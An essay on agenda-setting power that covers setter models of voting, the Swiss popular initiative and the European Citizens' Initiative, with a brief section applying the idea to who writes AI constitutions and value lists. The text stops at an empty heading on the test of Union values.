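# Distributing agenda power through citizen initiatives, petitions and randomly selected agenda setters

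## What it means to control the agenda

Agenda power is control over which options a deciding body considers, how they are worded and in what order they come up. The agenda setter is the person or body that holds this power over a given decision, such as a committee chair who picks the bills that reach the floor or a school board that writes the budget a town will vote on. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1960 that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power", a passage that Carpenter (2023) quotes at the start of his review of the field in *Agenda Democracy*.

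Carpenter defines an agenda as the subset of possible items to which institutions or the public confine their action. No parliament or electorate can attend to everything at once, so every agenda leaves things out. Carpenter does not consider this undemocratic in itself. The important questions are who decides what to leave out and whether anyone else can put an item back.

### Five powers in one

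Agenda power has five parts, which different people can hold. Proposing means putting an option forward. Screening means keeping an option out, either through a formal admissibility test (a check that a proposal must pass before anyone can support it, debate it or vote on it) or through obstruction. For example, Carpenter recounts how Southern members of the United States Congress used the Senate and the committees for generations to keep questions of racial equality off the floor.

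Scheduling determines when votes take place and in what order. Wording covers the text of the question, including any other measures the drafter attaches to it. Carpenter retells a case from the political scientist William Riker in which Senator Chauncey Depew of New York slowed a constitutional amendment for the popular election of senators by attaching a measure on federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept. Much of the public would have wanted a vote on popular election alone, but Depew's addition removed that option.

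The fifth power is the counter-proposal, an alternative that the authorities put forward in response to someone else's proposal. It can give them an advantage even though it only adds an option, because whoever proposes last can read the rival text before choosing their own.

### One proposal, take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the standard account of what a lone proposer can achieve. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind American local referendums, in which a board or bureau proposes next year's spending and residents vote yes or no. If residents vote no, spending falls back to a level set by law. This level is the status quo, meaning the outcome if no proposal passes.

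In a simple example, spending can range from 0 to 100. Each voter has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. (Romer and Rosenthal require only that each voter's liking rises to a single peak and then falls. Assuming that voters dislike equal distances above and below the peak equally makes the arithmetic easier.) The median voter, with half of the others on either side of her, wants 50. The status quo is 20. The setter, perhaps a school superintendent who sincerely believes in the value of schools, wants 90 and may make one proposal.

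A voter says yes if the proposal is closer to her favourite than 20 is. For a proposal *x*, the dividing line is halfway between 20 and *x*, at (20 + *x*)/2, and everyone whose favourite is above that line votes yes. To win a majority, the setter needs the median voter, whose favourite is 50, so the line must be below 50 and *x* below 80. If the setter proposes her own favourite, 90, the line is at 55, the median voter and everyone below her vote no, and the town gets 20. If the setter proposes 79, the line is at 49.5. The median voter is then 29 points from the proposal and 30 from the status quo, so she votes yes, as does everyone who wants more than she does. At exactly 80, the median voter is indifferent. Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes, which would give the setter 80. Without that convention, the setter can still get as close to 80 as she likes.

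So a town whose median voter wants 50 adopts almost 80, even though the vote was honest and everyone knew the facts. The median voter is hardly better off than if the town had stayed at 20, and the setter gets nearly all of the gain from moving.

Now suppose anyone can add an option, and somebody adds 50. If voters choose between 50 and 80, the line dividing them falls at 65, so the median voter and everyone below her, who form a majority, prefer 50. If they choose between 50 and 20, the line falls at 35, and 50 wins again. The same holds for any other number, so 50 wins in whatever order the options come up, as long as voters compare two at a time. The voters' preferences have not changed, so the setter's whole advantage came from what Romer and Rosenthal call "barriers to entry" for rival proposals.

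The setter's power also depends on the status quo, which is the fallback if voters reject her proposal. The worse it is for them, the more she can extract. In this example the highest level that can pass is 100 minus the fallback, so a fallback of 40 holds her to 60, while a fallback of 10 or less gives her the 90 she wanted. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may do better when an agency can levy some tax without asking them, because that raises the fallback. They also proposed testing the fallback's effect in Oregon, where each school district's fallback budget depended on what it had spent in 1916. Districts with a small 1916 base, some of which faced a fallback of zero, ought to be spending more now.

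Authorities can use the same arithmetic to limit their losses with a counter-proposal. Suppose the median voter is at 50, campaigners propose 70, and the authorities would rather stay at 20. In a vote between 20 and 70, 70 wins because it is closer to 50. If the authorities offer 31 instead, the midpoint between 31 and 70 is 50.5, so the median voter prefers 31. The authorities then give up 11 points instead of 50. This works only if nobody else can offer 50.

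All of this rests on strong assumptions: a single vote, full turnout, and a setter who knows exactly what voters want. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, himself called the structure the model imposes on politics "enormous" and "restrictive". I would rely on the model for the direction of the effect, but not for the exact figure of 80.

The assumption about entry matters most for remedies. Romer and Rosenthal thought their model also suited California-style popular initiatives, because drafting a new alternative and getting it onto the ballot costs so much. The barrier to entry remains if few people can afford to use their right to propose. Lupia (1992) therefore examined when voters can use initiatives to strengthen the will of the majority, and when well-organised minorities use them to gain control of the agenda.

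### Several issues and several votes

When a decision is about a single number, a rival option at the median is enough to remove the setter's advantage. When it has several dimensions, there may be no option that beats all the others, and the order of votes starts to matter. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies and three voters, who rank the policies as follows.

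| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The status quo is z, which the setter likes least. In each of three rounds, she proposes one policy to replace the current one. She proposes y, then x, then w, and all three pass.

The voters look ahead, and working backward from the last round shows why a majority accepts each proposal. In the last round w faces x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w. In the second round x faces y. If x wins, w will win the last round; if y wins, the last round will go to x, the only policy that can beat y. The voters are therefore again choosing between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 choose w by voting for x. In the first round, accepting y leads to w, while keeping z leads to x over the remaining two rounds, so the same two voters accept y.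 The final policy is w, even though all three voters prefer z, the policy they started with.

Ali and colleagues prove that a sole setter gets her favourite outcome, given enough rounds, whenever every other policy has some alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when policy has three or more dimensions. It also holds when she can include side payments in her proposals, so she benefits from bundling them with policy. The result assumes that the setter has no competitor and that the voting has a known end. They cite earlier models in which members can reopen the question indefinitely and the setter has much less power.

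### Dahl's requirement

Robert Dahl, the American democratic theorist, made final control of the agenda a requirement of democracy, separate from equality of votes. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that the people alone must be able to decide how matters get onto the agenda. Officials may sort proposals day to day, but the people need a way to overrule them.

The school budget shows why equal votes do not secure this. Every resident had an equal vote, but the setter had already decided what they would vote on. In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, whom Carpenter also quotes, described a wider form of the same power, in which someone who can confine public debate to questions harmless to himself never has to win a vote on the others. The point is much older than the models. According to Landauer (2023), in *Demos (a)kurios?*, ancient Greek writers and practising democrats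 agreed that democracy needed both popular decision-making and widely distributed agenda-setting powers.

Carpenter turns the requirement into three questions about any institution: how far its actual agenda is from the one the people want, whether those it disfavours can contest it, and whether the gap lasts.

### The list of values

AI developers already hold some agenda power. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish an AI constitution (OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec), a statement of the values and rules the developer trains its models to follow. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, objects that a few employees decide the content of these texts in private, although billions of people use the models. This power is still modest, because a developer can revise its text the next year and users can switch to a competitor.

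Suppose AI systems become so capable that whoever commands the best of them, here called the controller, can decide how the long-term future goes. The controller might be a company, a state or a smaller group. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes how people with rival moral views might share such a future. People with common-sense values could have the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, could have the other reachable galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it hoped for, but the bargain covers only the people someone has allowed to take part.

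The list of admissible values is the set of value systems that may take part. A controller could invite all of humanity to vote on the future, count the ballots honestly, and still decide the result by writing the list. It would only need to leave off any system that would have beaten its favourite, as the superintendent left off 50. The controller may also be able to choose what happens if its proposal fails, which the law decided for the superintendent. It might go on ruling alone, and the worse that prospect looks to voters, the more they will accept to avoid it. The question is whether any way of spreading agenda power could stop a controller from deciding alone which values anyone may consider.

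Control of the agenda matters more when a decision could cause lock-in, meaning that later people cannot in practice reverse it. Depew's manoeuvre only delayed the popular election of senators, which became the Seventeenth Amendment, but a value system left off the agenda before a lock-in may not get another chance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it technically feasible for lock-in to last millions of years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could achieve this. It would train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it command of the police and military machines, store copies of it in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors have not drifted.

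Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this could be done with advances in controlling AI that nobody has made yet. They leave open how likely anyone is to want it. Lock-in also doesn't require change to be impossible. In some of the cases that worry Forethought most, the rulers could change course but never do. Finnveden and colleagues also define a "global value lock-in", after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and will very probably never adopt any from outside it. A controller's list, once enforced, would come close to that. It would also give the voting a fixed end, which benefits the setter in the model by Ali and colleagues.

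Opening the list to everyone would not solve the problem either, because some people would use their share of the future to torment others, or for extortion. In Forethought's example, Alice cares nothing for animals and threatens to mistreat great numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. If suffering weighs more heavily than happiness, carrying out such threats with even a small share of resources could destroy most of the value of the future. A ban on threats would be narrower than a ban on value systems, but Forethought is unsure whether the parties would agree to a legal order that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last.

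The list needs an admissibility test, but the test gives someone the screening power that a self-serving controller would most want. Majority rule does not remove this danger, because a majority could forbid things that matter little to it but a great deal to a minority. Frazier holds that some positions may be out of bounds and that the public should help decide which.

Three older methods spread agenda power beyond a single setter. The first is the petition, in which citizens who collect enough signatures can force a popular vote on their own proposal, or at least put it before a government or parliament. The second is sortition, or selection by lot, which can fill an agenda council with ordinary citizens who choose the subjects that others deliberate or vote on. The third is rotation, in which the chair passes from one holder to the next on a timetable or, as in David Baron and John Ferejohn's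 model of a legislature, at random.

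## The Swiss popular initiative

The popular initiative lets Swiss voters who collect enough signatures put an amendment to the federal constitution to a binding national vote, even if the government and parliament oppose it. According to Swissinfo's *How Swiss direct democracy works*, voters have had this right since 1891, and no other country holds as many such votes. In the school-budget example, an initiative would let residents who wanted to spend 50 put that amount on the ballot themselves.

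The popular initiative gives citizens only one part of agenda power, the power to propose. Parliament decides whether an initiative is admissible and can write a counter-proposal, and the government chooses the voting day. If voters approve the amendment, parliament writes the law that implements it.

### From launch to vote

An initiative on cash that came to a vote in March 2026 went through almost every stage of the procedure. The Freedom Movement Switzerland, a small group outside parliament, wanted the constitution to guarantee that enough coins and banknotes always circulate and to require a popular vote before any other currency could replace the franc.

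An initiative starts with a committee of 7 to 27 voters, which registers its text with the Federal Chancellery, the government's administrative office. The Chancellery checks the signature sheet and can change a misleading title, but it does not judge the proposal. Once the Chancellery has published the text, the committee has 18 months to collect signatures from 100,000 voters, less than 2 percent of the electorate. Officials in each signer's commune check the names against the electoral register. The cash committee began collecting in August 2021 and handed in its sheets in February 2023, just within the limit.

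Parliament applies the admissibility test only after the signatures have been submitted. Unity of form means that the text must be entirely a finished draft or entirely a general request that parliament turns into a draft. Almost all committees submit a finished draft, because parliament then has no say over the wording. Unity of subject means that the parts of a proposal must belong together, so that voters do not have to accept one measure to get another. This rule prohibits the kind of bundling that Senator Depew used in the United States Senate. A proposal must also respect mandatory international law, the small core of rules that no state may set aside, such as the bans on torture, genocide and returning refugees to persecution. It may conflict with ordinary treaties and with most of the European Convention on Human Rights and still be admissible.

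Parliament has invalidated only four initiatives in full. One, from the 1950s, would have required cuts in military spending that parliament thought impossible to carry out in time. Two broke the rule on unity of subject, and the fourth, on asylum, would have sent refugees back to persecution. Parliament can also take milder steps, as in 1921, when it split an initiative on foreigners into separate votes on naturalisation and expulsion, according to Gabriela Rohner's study of every federal initiative up to 2010 (Rohner (2012), *Die Wirksamkeit von Volksinitiativen im Bund 1848–2010*).

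Rühli and Adler, in *More democracy through greater focus*, object that parliament has a conflict of interest because it judges proposals that usually go against its own majority. Writing for Avenir Suisse, a think tank funded by companies, they would have the Chancellery check the content before signature collection begins. The conflict is real, but parliament has excluded only four initiatives in more than a century, which suggests that it has rarely exploited its position. Politicians need votes, so they probably dislike telling 100,000 people that their signatures don't count.

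The government and parliament cannot change a drafted initiative, but they can recommend that voters reject it and can make a counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal is a rival amendment on the same ballot. An indirect one is an ordinary law that takes effect if voters reject the initiative or the committee withdraws it. The committee can withdraw the initiative until the government sets the voting day, and it can make the withdrawal conditional on the promised law not being rejected in a referendum. The committee can use this power to bargain, because parliament may grant part of what the committee wanted in return for a withdrawal.

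In the cash case, parliament wrote a direct counter-proposal that moved two rules from statute into the constitution, namely that the currency is the franc and that the National Bank must ensure the supply of cash. The committee did not withdraw its initiative. According to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse März 2026* (2026), one of the voter surveys that the government commissions after each national ballot, 54.4 percent of voters rejected the initiative, while 73.4 percent accepted the counter-proposal. The Yes shares of 45.6 and 73.4 percent add up to 119 percent, so at least roughly a fifth of voters must have said yes to both.

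Until 1987, Swiss voters could not vote yes to both an initiative and parliament's counter-proposal. Suppose that 40 of every 100 voters want no change, 35 prefer the initiative and 25 prefer the counter-proposal, and that all 60 reformers prefer either proposal to no change. Under the old rule, both proposals would fail although a majority wants reform. Parliament could therefore defeat an initiative by offering something similar. Today the 60 can vote yes to both, and a tie-break question asks which proposal should prevail if both pass. The 40 opponents of change may answer it too. They will probably choose the counter-proposal if it is the milder text, and it would then win by 65 to 35.

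The reform removed the trap, but parliament still has the advantage of proposing last, and nobody else may add a third option. Parliament defeated the initiative on cash by offering voters rules that were already law.

An amendment needs a majority of both voters and cantons, Switzerland's member states. Six of the 26 cantons have half a vote each, so there are 23 cantonal votes and an initiative needs 12. The cantonal requirement gives more weight to people in small cantons. According to Swissinfo, it has only twice blocked an initiative that most voters supported, in 1955 and 2020. The 2020 initiative concerned the conduct of Swiss companies abroad.

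The authorities once had a cruder way of dealing with initiatives, which was to delay them. Rohner's list includes an initiative on press freedom that the Social Democrats submitted in 1935 and parliament struck off without a vote in 1978. A committee that submitted an initiative on taxation in 1934 withdrew it in 1953, before the government had reported on it. Parliament now has 30 months to take a position on an initiative, or 42 if it is working on a counter-proposal.

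### What the votes have changed

Voters accepted 26 of the about 235 initiatives they voted on between 1891 and the end of 2024, or roughly one in nine. Fourteen of the 26 passed in this century. The acceptance rate has risen. Rühli and Adler count 12 acceptances in 145 votes up to 2001, and 10 in the next 53.

A defeated initiative can still have an effect. In 1989 a pacifist group asked voters to abolish the army, and 36 percent said yes. Swissinfo's *Every three months, a revolution*, by the journalist Lukas Leuzinger, describes how the result shocked the political and military elite, which had expected far less support. When the same group proposed a ban on arms exports in the 1990s, parliament quickly tightened the law on arms sales, and the initiative won only a little over 20 percent of the vote.

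Rohner tried to measure such effects systematically. She rated each initiative on a six-step scale, from 0 for no legal effect, through a small, medium or far-reaching success, to 5 for a full one. Initiatives were difficult to classify when voters rejected them but the law changed anyway. To decide whether a later law counted as an indirect counter-proposal, she looked at its timing, its place in the procedure and its subject, and examined 54 initiatives individually. Her appendix sorts the 155 initiatives that voters had rejected by the end of 2010 as follows.

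| What the authorities offered | Rejected initiatives |
|---|---|
| No counter-proposal | 92 |
| Direct counter-proposal, accepted by voters | 6 |
| Direct counter-proposal, also rejected | 7 |
| Indirect counter-proposal that took effect | 43 |
| Indirect counter-proposal that never took effect | 9 |

Two initiatives met both kinds of counter-proposal and appear twice, so the law changed after 47 of the 155 defeats.

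Leuzinger reports that more than half of all initiatives voted on led to a change in the law, mostly through counter-proposals. Her table shows a lower share. Voters had accepted 18 initiatives by the end of 2010, and adding the 47 that changed the law through counter-proposals gives 65 out of 173, or about 38 percent. The larger share may include initiatives that never reached a vote because their committees withdrew them after winning a concession. The table does support her finding about counter-proposals, which changed the law more than twice as often as victories at the ballot box.

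Some of those 47 changes might have happened without an initiative. A campaign to ban spirits lost in May 1929, and less than a year later voters accepted new constitutional rules on alcohol, which looks like a concession. But Rohner also counts the military penal code of 1927 as an answer to an initiative against military courts that failed in 1921. With a gap of six years, it is harder to know whether parliament would have passed the code anyway.

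Wagschal, in *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz und die Wirkung auf die Staatstätigkeit*, is more sceptical about the initiative's power to bring change. He analysed every federal vote from 1848 to 2022, mainly for its effect on public finances and social policy, and found that direct democracy as a whole restrained state activity. The optional referendum, with which 50,000 citizens can force a vote on a law that parliament has passed, restrained it most. He describes the initiative's accelerating effect as small and indirect. His test, whether initiatives enlarge the state, is narrower than Rohner's, so both can be right.

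### Who uses the right

Ordinary citizens sometimes bring an initiative to a vote on their own. Relatives of a young victim started an initiative on the lifelong detention of dangerous offenders without the backing of any party, and voters accepted it in 2004. But most committees have an organisation behind them. Unions, environmental groups and parties fill Rohner's list, and the supermarket chain Denner submitted an initiative on consumer protection in 1984.

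Leemann (2015), in *Political Conflict and Direct Democracy*, explains why a party would go to this expense for a vote it expects to lose. An initiative forces every competitor to take a public position on a subject the party has chosen. It works best on a subject that unites the party's supporters and divides a competitor's. Centre-right voters in Switzerland tend to agree about the economy and disagree about identity and immigration, so the right-wing Swiss People's Party regularly launches initiatives on immigration and Europe. Centre-left voters disagree more about redistribution, which gives the Social Democrats a reason to choose economic subjects.

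Leemann counted the initiatives that committees submitted between 1920 and 2011. The yearly average was about 2.4 until the mid-1920s, then fell to 0.8, and rose to 3.2 from the late 1960s. He attributes the rise to growing competition between parties rather than to a sudden change in their strategy.

Researchers disagree about how far parties have taken over the initiative. Lutz (2011), in *Geringer Reformbedarf trotz Funktionswandel der Volksinitiative*, wrote that initiatives were increasingly becoming a campaign tool controlled by well-organised associations and parties. In 2010, the year before a federal election, parties launched 8 of the 15 new initiatives, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Initiatives populaires lancées d'année en année depuis 2007*. But Caroni and Vatter (2016), in *Vom Ventil zum Wahlkampfinstrument?*, found no clear trend over the previous 30 years from an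 outlet for neglected minorities towards a tool for parties. The 2010 figure is weak evidence against their finding because it covers a single busy year before an election. It seems safer to say that parties have long used the right alongside everyone else.

Money affects Swiss federal votes less than critics feared. *Can't buy me votes?* (Jaquet, Sciarini and Gava, 2021) examined 323 votes between 1981 and 2019 and found that the strength of the parties siding with the government was crucial. Spending had a small additional effect, and each franc helped the challengers more than the government's side, which usually had more to spend. Because campaigners spend most when they expect a close result, the paper used party strength to estimate the expected result of each vote. A 1982 study which claimed that rich interests could buy a vote had relied on simple correlations between newspaper advertisements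 and results in 40 ballots, without this adjustment.

*Unequal Representation and Direct Democracy* (Wagner, 2021) bears on Lupia's question of whether initiatives strengthen the majority or let organised minorities capture the agenda. It used 399 survey questions about possible policy changes, asked between 1987 and 2017, to test whose opinions predicted what happened next. Subjects that reached the agenda through initiatives followed the preferences of the median voter more closely than those of the upper class, while subjects that the government put forward strongly reflected the preferences of rich and well-educated people.

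The final laws also favoured the rich and well educated, about as much as in countries without initiatives. Swissinfo's *Swiss direct democracy found to better reflect what citizens want* reports that Wagner's later research found the elite still has more influence on laws, but less than elsewhere. Parliament still writes most laws, and initiatives are expensive to start. Both results depend on which questions pollsters asked, so the data leave out any concern the surveys didn't cover.

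Voters are also unrepresentative of the country. Turnout in the November 2025 ballot was 65 percent among men aged 65 or over and 23 percent among people with no party attachment, according to gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX* (2026). People without the time or confidence to vote four times a year gain little from a wider choice of proposals.

### The forged signatures

Collecting 100,000 signatures takes either many volunteers or money. Paying a company to collect them is legal under federal law (Tschentscher and Blonski, *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz*, report on 2010 and 2011), and some committees pay a few francs per signature.

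In September 2024 the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* reported that people working for companies that sell signatures had forged them on a large scale, for about a dozen federal initiatives. The Federal Chancellery had already filed a criminal complaint in 2022, but few voters knew of it. Noémie Roten, a leader of a campaign to extend compulsory service to all citizens, was among those who raised the alarm. Communes were rejecting an unusually high share of the signatures her committee had bought.

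Commune officials can check that a person exists, may vote and has not signed twice. They generally cannot tell who actually signed, so a forger who copies a real voter's details has a good chance of going undetected. The Chancellery said it had no solid evidence that any initiative had reached a vote without enough genuine signatures. Still, the forgery affair cast doubt on whether meeting the threshold shows, as it is supposed to, that 100,000 people want a vote.

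The Chancellery responded with closer monitoring and a voluntary code of conduct for committees and collecting companies. The government also supported limited trials of electronic collection, in which a voter's verified identity would replace handwriting. Some politicians wanted to ban paid collection, as the canton of Neuchâtel had already done. A ban would remove the motive for forgery, but it would also make it harder for groups with money and few volunteers to use the right of initiative, without affecting the large parties and unions.

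Roten's initiative went to a vote in November 2025. Every canton and 84.1 percent of voters rejected it, as Bousfield reports in *Switzerland says no to expanding civil service and new inheritance tax*. The signatures had secured it a place on the ballot, but they were almost no indication of how much support it had.

### The minaret ban

The first initiative that voters accepted, in 1893, banned slaughtering animals without stunning them first, which made Jewish ritual slaughter illegal. Rohner lists its sponsors as the animal protection societies of Bern and Aargau "sowie Antisemiten" (and antisemites). Another initiative singled out Muslims more than a century later.

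The initiative to ban minarets grew out of a planning dispute. In 2005 a Turkish cultural association in Wangen bei Olten, a small town in the canton of Solothurn, applied to put a six-metre minaret on its roof. Neighbours objected and the commune refused, but the cantonal authorities allowed the project and the courts upheld their decision. Politicians from the Swiss People's Party and a small Christian party, the Federal Democratic Union, then formed a committee and in 2007 began collecting signatures for a national ban. Switzerland had four minarets at the time. The committee's one-sentence amendment read, "The construction of minarets is prohibited." Its members called the minaret a symbol of a claim to political power.

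The proposal passed the admissibility test easily. It was a finished draft on a single subject, and the government concluded that a ban would violate the freedom of religion and the protection from discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights, but not mandatory international law. Parliament therefore declared the initiative valid, but recommended a No by a large majority and offered no counter-proposal.

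The campaign became notorious for a poster that showed a veiled woman in front of black minarets, drawn to look like missiles, on a Swiss flag. Some cities banned the poster from public space and others allowed it. Polls indicated that the initiative would clearly fail, but on 29 November 2009, 57.5 percent of voters approved it, and it carried 19.5 of the 23 cantonal votes. The four existing minarets stayed, and the ban is still in the constitution. Opponents complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared the complaints inadmissible in 2011 because the applicants were not themselves planning to build a minaret.

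Most Muslims in Switzerland did not have Swiss citizenship in 2009, so they could neither vote on the minaret ban nor sign an initiative to repeal it. Women could not use the popular initiative either until 1971, and in 1959 the all-male electorate rejected women's suffrage by a large majority. The right to propose protects only people who can already vote, and others cannot use it to gain the vote.

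Voters do not accept every proposal of this kind. In 1937 they rejected a fascist movement's proposal to ban Freemasonry, and they have rejected a series of initiatives against what their sponsors called the "over-foreignisation" of the country. But that protection depends on the mood of a majority. A stricter admissibility test, such as one requiring initiatives to respect the whole Convention, could have stopped the minaret ban before the vote. Such a test would also have excluded far more than four initiatives in a century, and some of those exclusions would have been matters of opinion.

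### The 2014 immigration vote

A majority can also win a vote without getting what it voted for. On 9 February 2014, 50.3 percent of voters accepted the People's Party's initiative "Against mass immigration", by a margin of fewer than 20,000 votes out of 2.9 million. The new article required the authorities to limit immigration with annual quotas, give Swiss citizens priority for jobs, and renegotiate any conflicting treaties within three years.

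The main treaty that quotas would break was the agreement on free movement with the European Union, which lets EU citizens live and work in Switzerland. If Switzerland ended it, six other agreements, including one on trade barriers, would lapse too. The EU refused to renegotiate, and the initiative had no provision for a refusal.

In December 2016 parliament passed an implementing law without quotas. It required employers in occupations with high unemployment to report vacancies to the public job centres first, so that people already looking for work in Switzerland could apply before others. The People's Party accused parliament of betraying the constitution but did not call a referendum, which could have struck down the law but could not have introduced quotas.

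Kley (2015), in *Die Umsetzung von Volksinitiativen aus politisch-historischer Sicht*, shows that parliament has long resisted initiatives it dislikes by implementing them only in part. Rühli and Adler say that hardly any accepted initiative has taken effect as its backers intended, and they worry that voters will support radical proposals more carelessly if they expect parliament to soften them. They suggest a compulsory referendum on the implementing law, which would return the final decision to voters. Without a check like this, parliament regains through implementation much of the control it loses when citizens put proposals on the ballot.

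Parliament could point out, however, that voters had approved the treaties with the EU in 2000, had since voted to extend free movement, and had not been asked in 2014 whether they would give up the treaties for quotas. The People's Party put that choice to them in 2020 with an initiative to end free movement, and 61.7 percent voted no. On this reading, parliament correctly guessed what a majority would have chosen if the question had been clear, although the popular initiative was meant to make such guesses unnecessary.

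The party's next initiative, "No to a Switzerland with 10 million!", left less room for interpretation. It would have capped the resident population at 10 million until 2050 and, as a last resort, required the government to end free movement. About 9.1 million people lived in the country at the end of 2025, some 1.7 million more than when free movement began in 2002, according to the Swiss government's *Popular initiative* (2026). On 14 June 2026, 54.79 percent of voters rejected the cap, according to IamExpat's *SVP’s “No 10 million Switzerland!” initiative fails in referendum vote* (2026).

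gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026), a survey of 3,305 voters, found that many people shared the concern about overcrowding but thought that a fixed limit went too far and would put the economy and foreign relations at risk. A direct counter-proposal might have suited them, but the ballot offered only the cap or no change. The party still got some of what Leemann would have predicted. blue News' *The SVP loses—and still wins* argues that its language on migration has reached the political centre, and Bloomberg (2026) reported that lawmakers had proposed a tax on immigrants ahead of a vote on new agreements with the EU, which it expected in 2027 or 2028.

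## The European Citizens' Initiative

The European Citizens' Initiative lets a million citizens of the European Union ask the European Commission, the Union's executive, to propose a law. The Commission must answer in public, but it may refuse, and no popular vote follows if it does. The procedure is therefore an agenda initiative, which gives citizens a right to have their proposal considered. The Lisbon Treaty created it, and organisers have been able to use it since April 2012.

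The Commission had registered 135 initiatives by July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts online age-check bid, but rejects immigration freeze as discriminatory*. Only fifteen have collected enough valid signatures. The fifteenth, which Lempkowicz describes in *European Commission to examine European citizens' initiative*, calls on the EU to suspend its association agreement with Israel, and the Commission must reply by 12 May 2027. The Commission has answered the other fourteen, which together collected almost 17.8 million signatures, according to ECI Forum's *European Citizens' Initiative* (2026).

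### Why the Commission does the proposing

In most democracies, members of parliament can introduce bills, but in the EU nearly every law begins as a Commission proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, can then amend, adopt or reject it. Both can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission may decline.

The superintendent in the school-budget example had more power than the Commission in one respect, because nobody could amend her proposal. But the Commission can keep a subject away from the legislators altogether by proposing nothing, which leaves existing law in place.

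The treaties give the Commission this near-monopoly so that proposals come from a body that is independent of the national governments and acts in the general interest. Michal Bobek, who advised the Court of Justice as an advocate general, defended the arrangement in a case about a citizens' initiative. Vogiatzis (2020), in *The Commission's 'Communication' on a Successful European Citizens' Initiative before the Court*, reports that he argued the Commission could lose its independence if a fairly small number of citizens could bind it. Bobek added that a binding initiative would give its signers more power than Parliament and the Council, whose requests do not bind the Commission.

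The comparison with Parliament is the more persuasive argument, since a million people are less than 1 percent of the EU's voters. But it shows only that citizens should not outrank Parliament. Giving both a right to propose legislation would also solve that problem, although every member state would have to agree to change the treaties.

### From registration to reply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/788* (2019) sets out the procedure. An initiative needs at least seven organisers who live in seven different member states. They describe their aims in at most 1,100 characters and may attach a draft law. The Commission has two months to decide whether to register the initiative, and organisers may collect signatures only after it is registered. They choose a starting date within six months of registration and have 12 months from that date to collect signatures.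 The Commission translates the text into all the official languages and provides a free online system for signing.

Besides collecting a million signatures overall, organisers must reach a minimum number in at least seven of the 27 member states. Each country's minimum is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the total number of seats, currently 720. Germany has 96 seats, so its minimum is 69,120, while Malta has six seats and a minimum of 4,320. The six lowest minimums add up to 30,960, so organisers could in principle collect almost 97 percent of their signatures in Germany. The rule prevents a purely national campaign from succeeding but doesn't ensure that support is spread evenly.

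National authorities have three months to check the signatures and may do so by random sampling. Campaigns need a margin for signatures that fail this check. The Israel initiative reported 1,300,129 signatures, according to citizens-initiative.eu's *Ongoing ECIs* (2026), a list kept by a campaign group. Only 1,117,104 of them were valid, a loss of about 14 percent.

Once the organisers submit a valid initiative, the Commission has to meet them within a month, and Parliament has to hold a public hearing within three months. Within six months, the Commission must publish its legal and political conclusions and explain what action, if any, it intends to take and why. If everyone uses the full time allowed, almost three years pass between the request to register and the Commission's reply.

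If the Commission promises a law, it must announce a timetable, but the Regulation provides no penalty for missing it. Parliament assesses what the Commission has done but cannot make it do more.

### The registration test

The Commission decides whether an initiative is admissible before anyone signs it, whereas the Swiss parliament does so afterwards. Besides checking formal conditions about the organisers, the Commission must refuse any initiative that is manifestly outside its powers to propose a legal act, manifestly abusive, frivolous or vexatious, or manifestly contrary to the Union's values and the rights in its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The word "manifestly" means that doubtful proposals should go ahead.

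Until July 2026, the Commission refused to register initiatives on the ground that they fell outside its powers, according to Alemanno (2026), a law professor whose organisation, The Good Lobby, supports citizens' campaigns. He says the Commission has refused one initiative as contrary to EU values and none as abusive or frivolous.

The Commission can find that an initiative falls outside its powers because of the kind of measure it requests. In September 2025 it refused to register an initiative on the ethics of elected representatives because the organisers had asked for a recommendation to member states and political parties, and only requests for legal acts qualify, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission rejects ECI registration calling for initiatives on ethics* (2025). The Commission must explain this kind of objection within a month, and the organisers can then amend their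 text. It can also register part of an initiative if the rest falls outside its powers. The Regulation offers neither option for an initiative that is refused as contrary to EU values.

### Stop TTIP

The Commission has sometimes read its own powers too narrowly. In 2014 the organisers of Stop TTIP asked it to end negotiations with the United States on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, and not to conclude a similar trade agreement with Canada. The Commission refused to register the initiative. It argued that a mandate to negotiate was only a preparatory step between EU institutions, and that citizens could ask it to propose a legal act but not to refrain from proposing one. On that view, citizens could have used the procedure only after negotiations had ended.

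In May 2017 the General Court, which hears such challenges first, annulled the refusal. In *Efler v Commission*, it held that a negotiating mandate was a legal act and that citizens could oppose an act as well as request one. The judges regarded the initiative as a legitimate way to start a democratic debate without waiting for a finished treaty.

This victory came too late for the organisers to use. According to citizens-initiative.eu, they had collected 3.26 million signatures by 2015 in an unofficial initiative that imitated the official rules, and they collected none after the Commission finally registered the official one. By the time of registration, the EU had signed the agreement with Canada, and the talks with the United States had stalled. Alemanno credits the campaign with helping to transform Europe's debate on trade. If he is right, the publicity probably mattered more than the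 formal procedure, since nobody was obliged to reply to the unofficial signatures.

### The test of Union values

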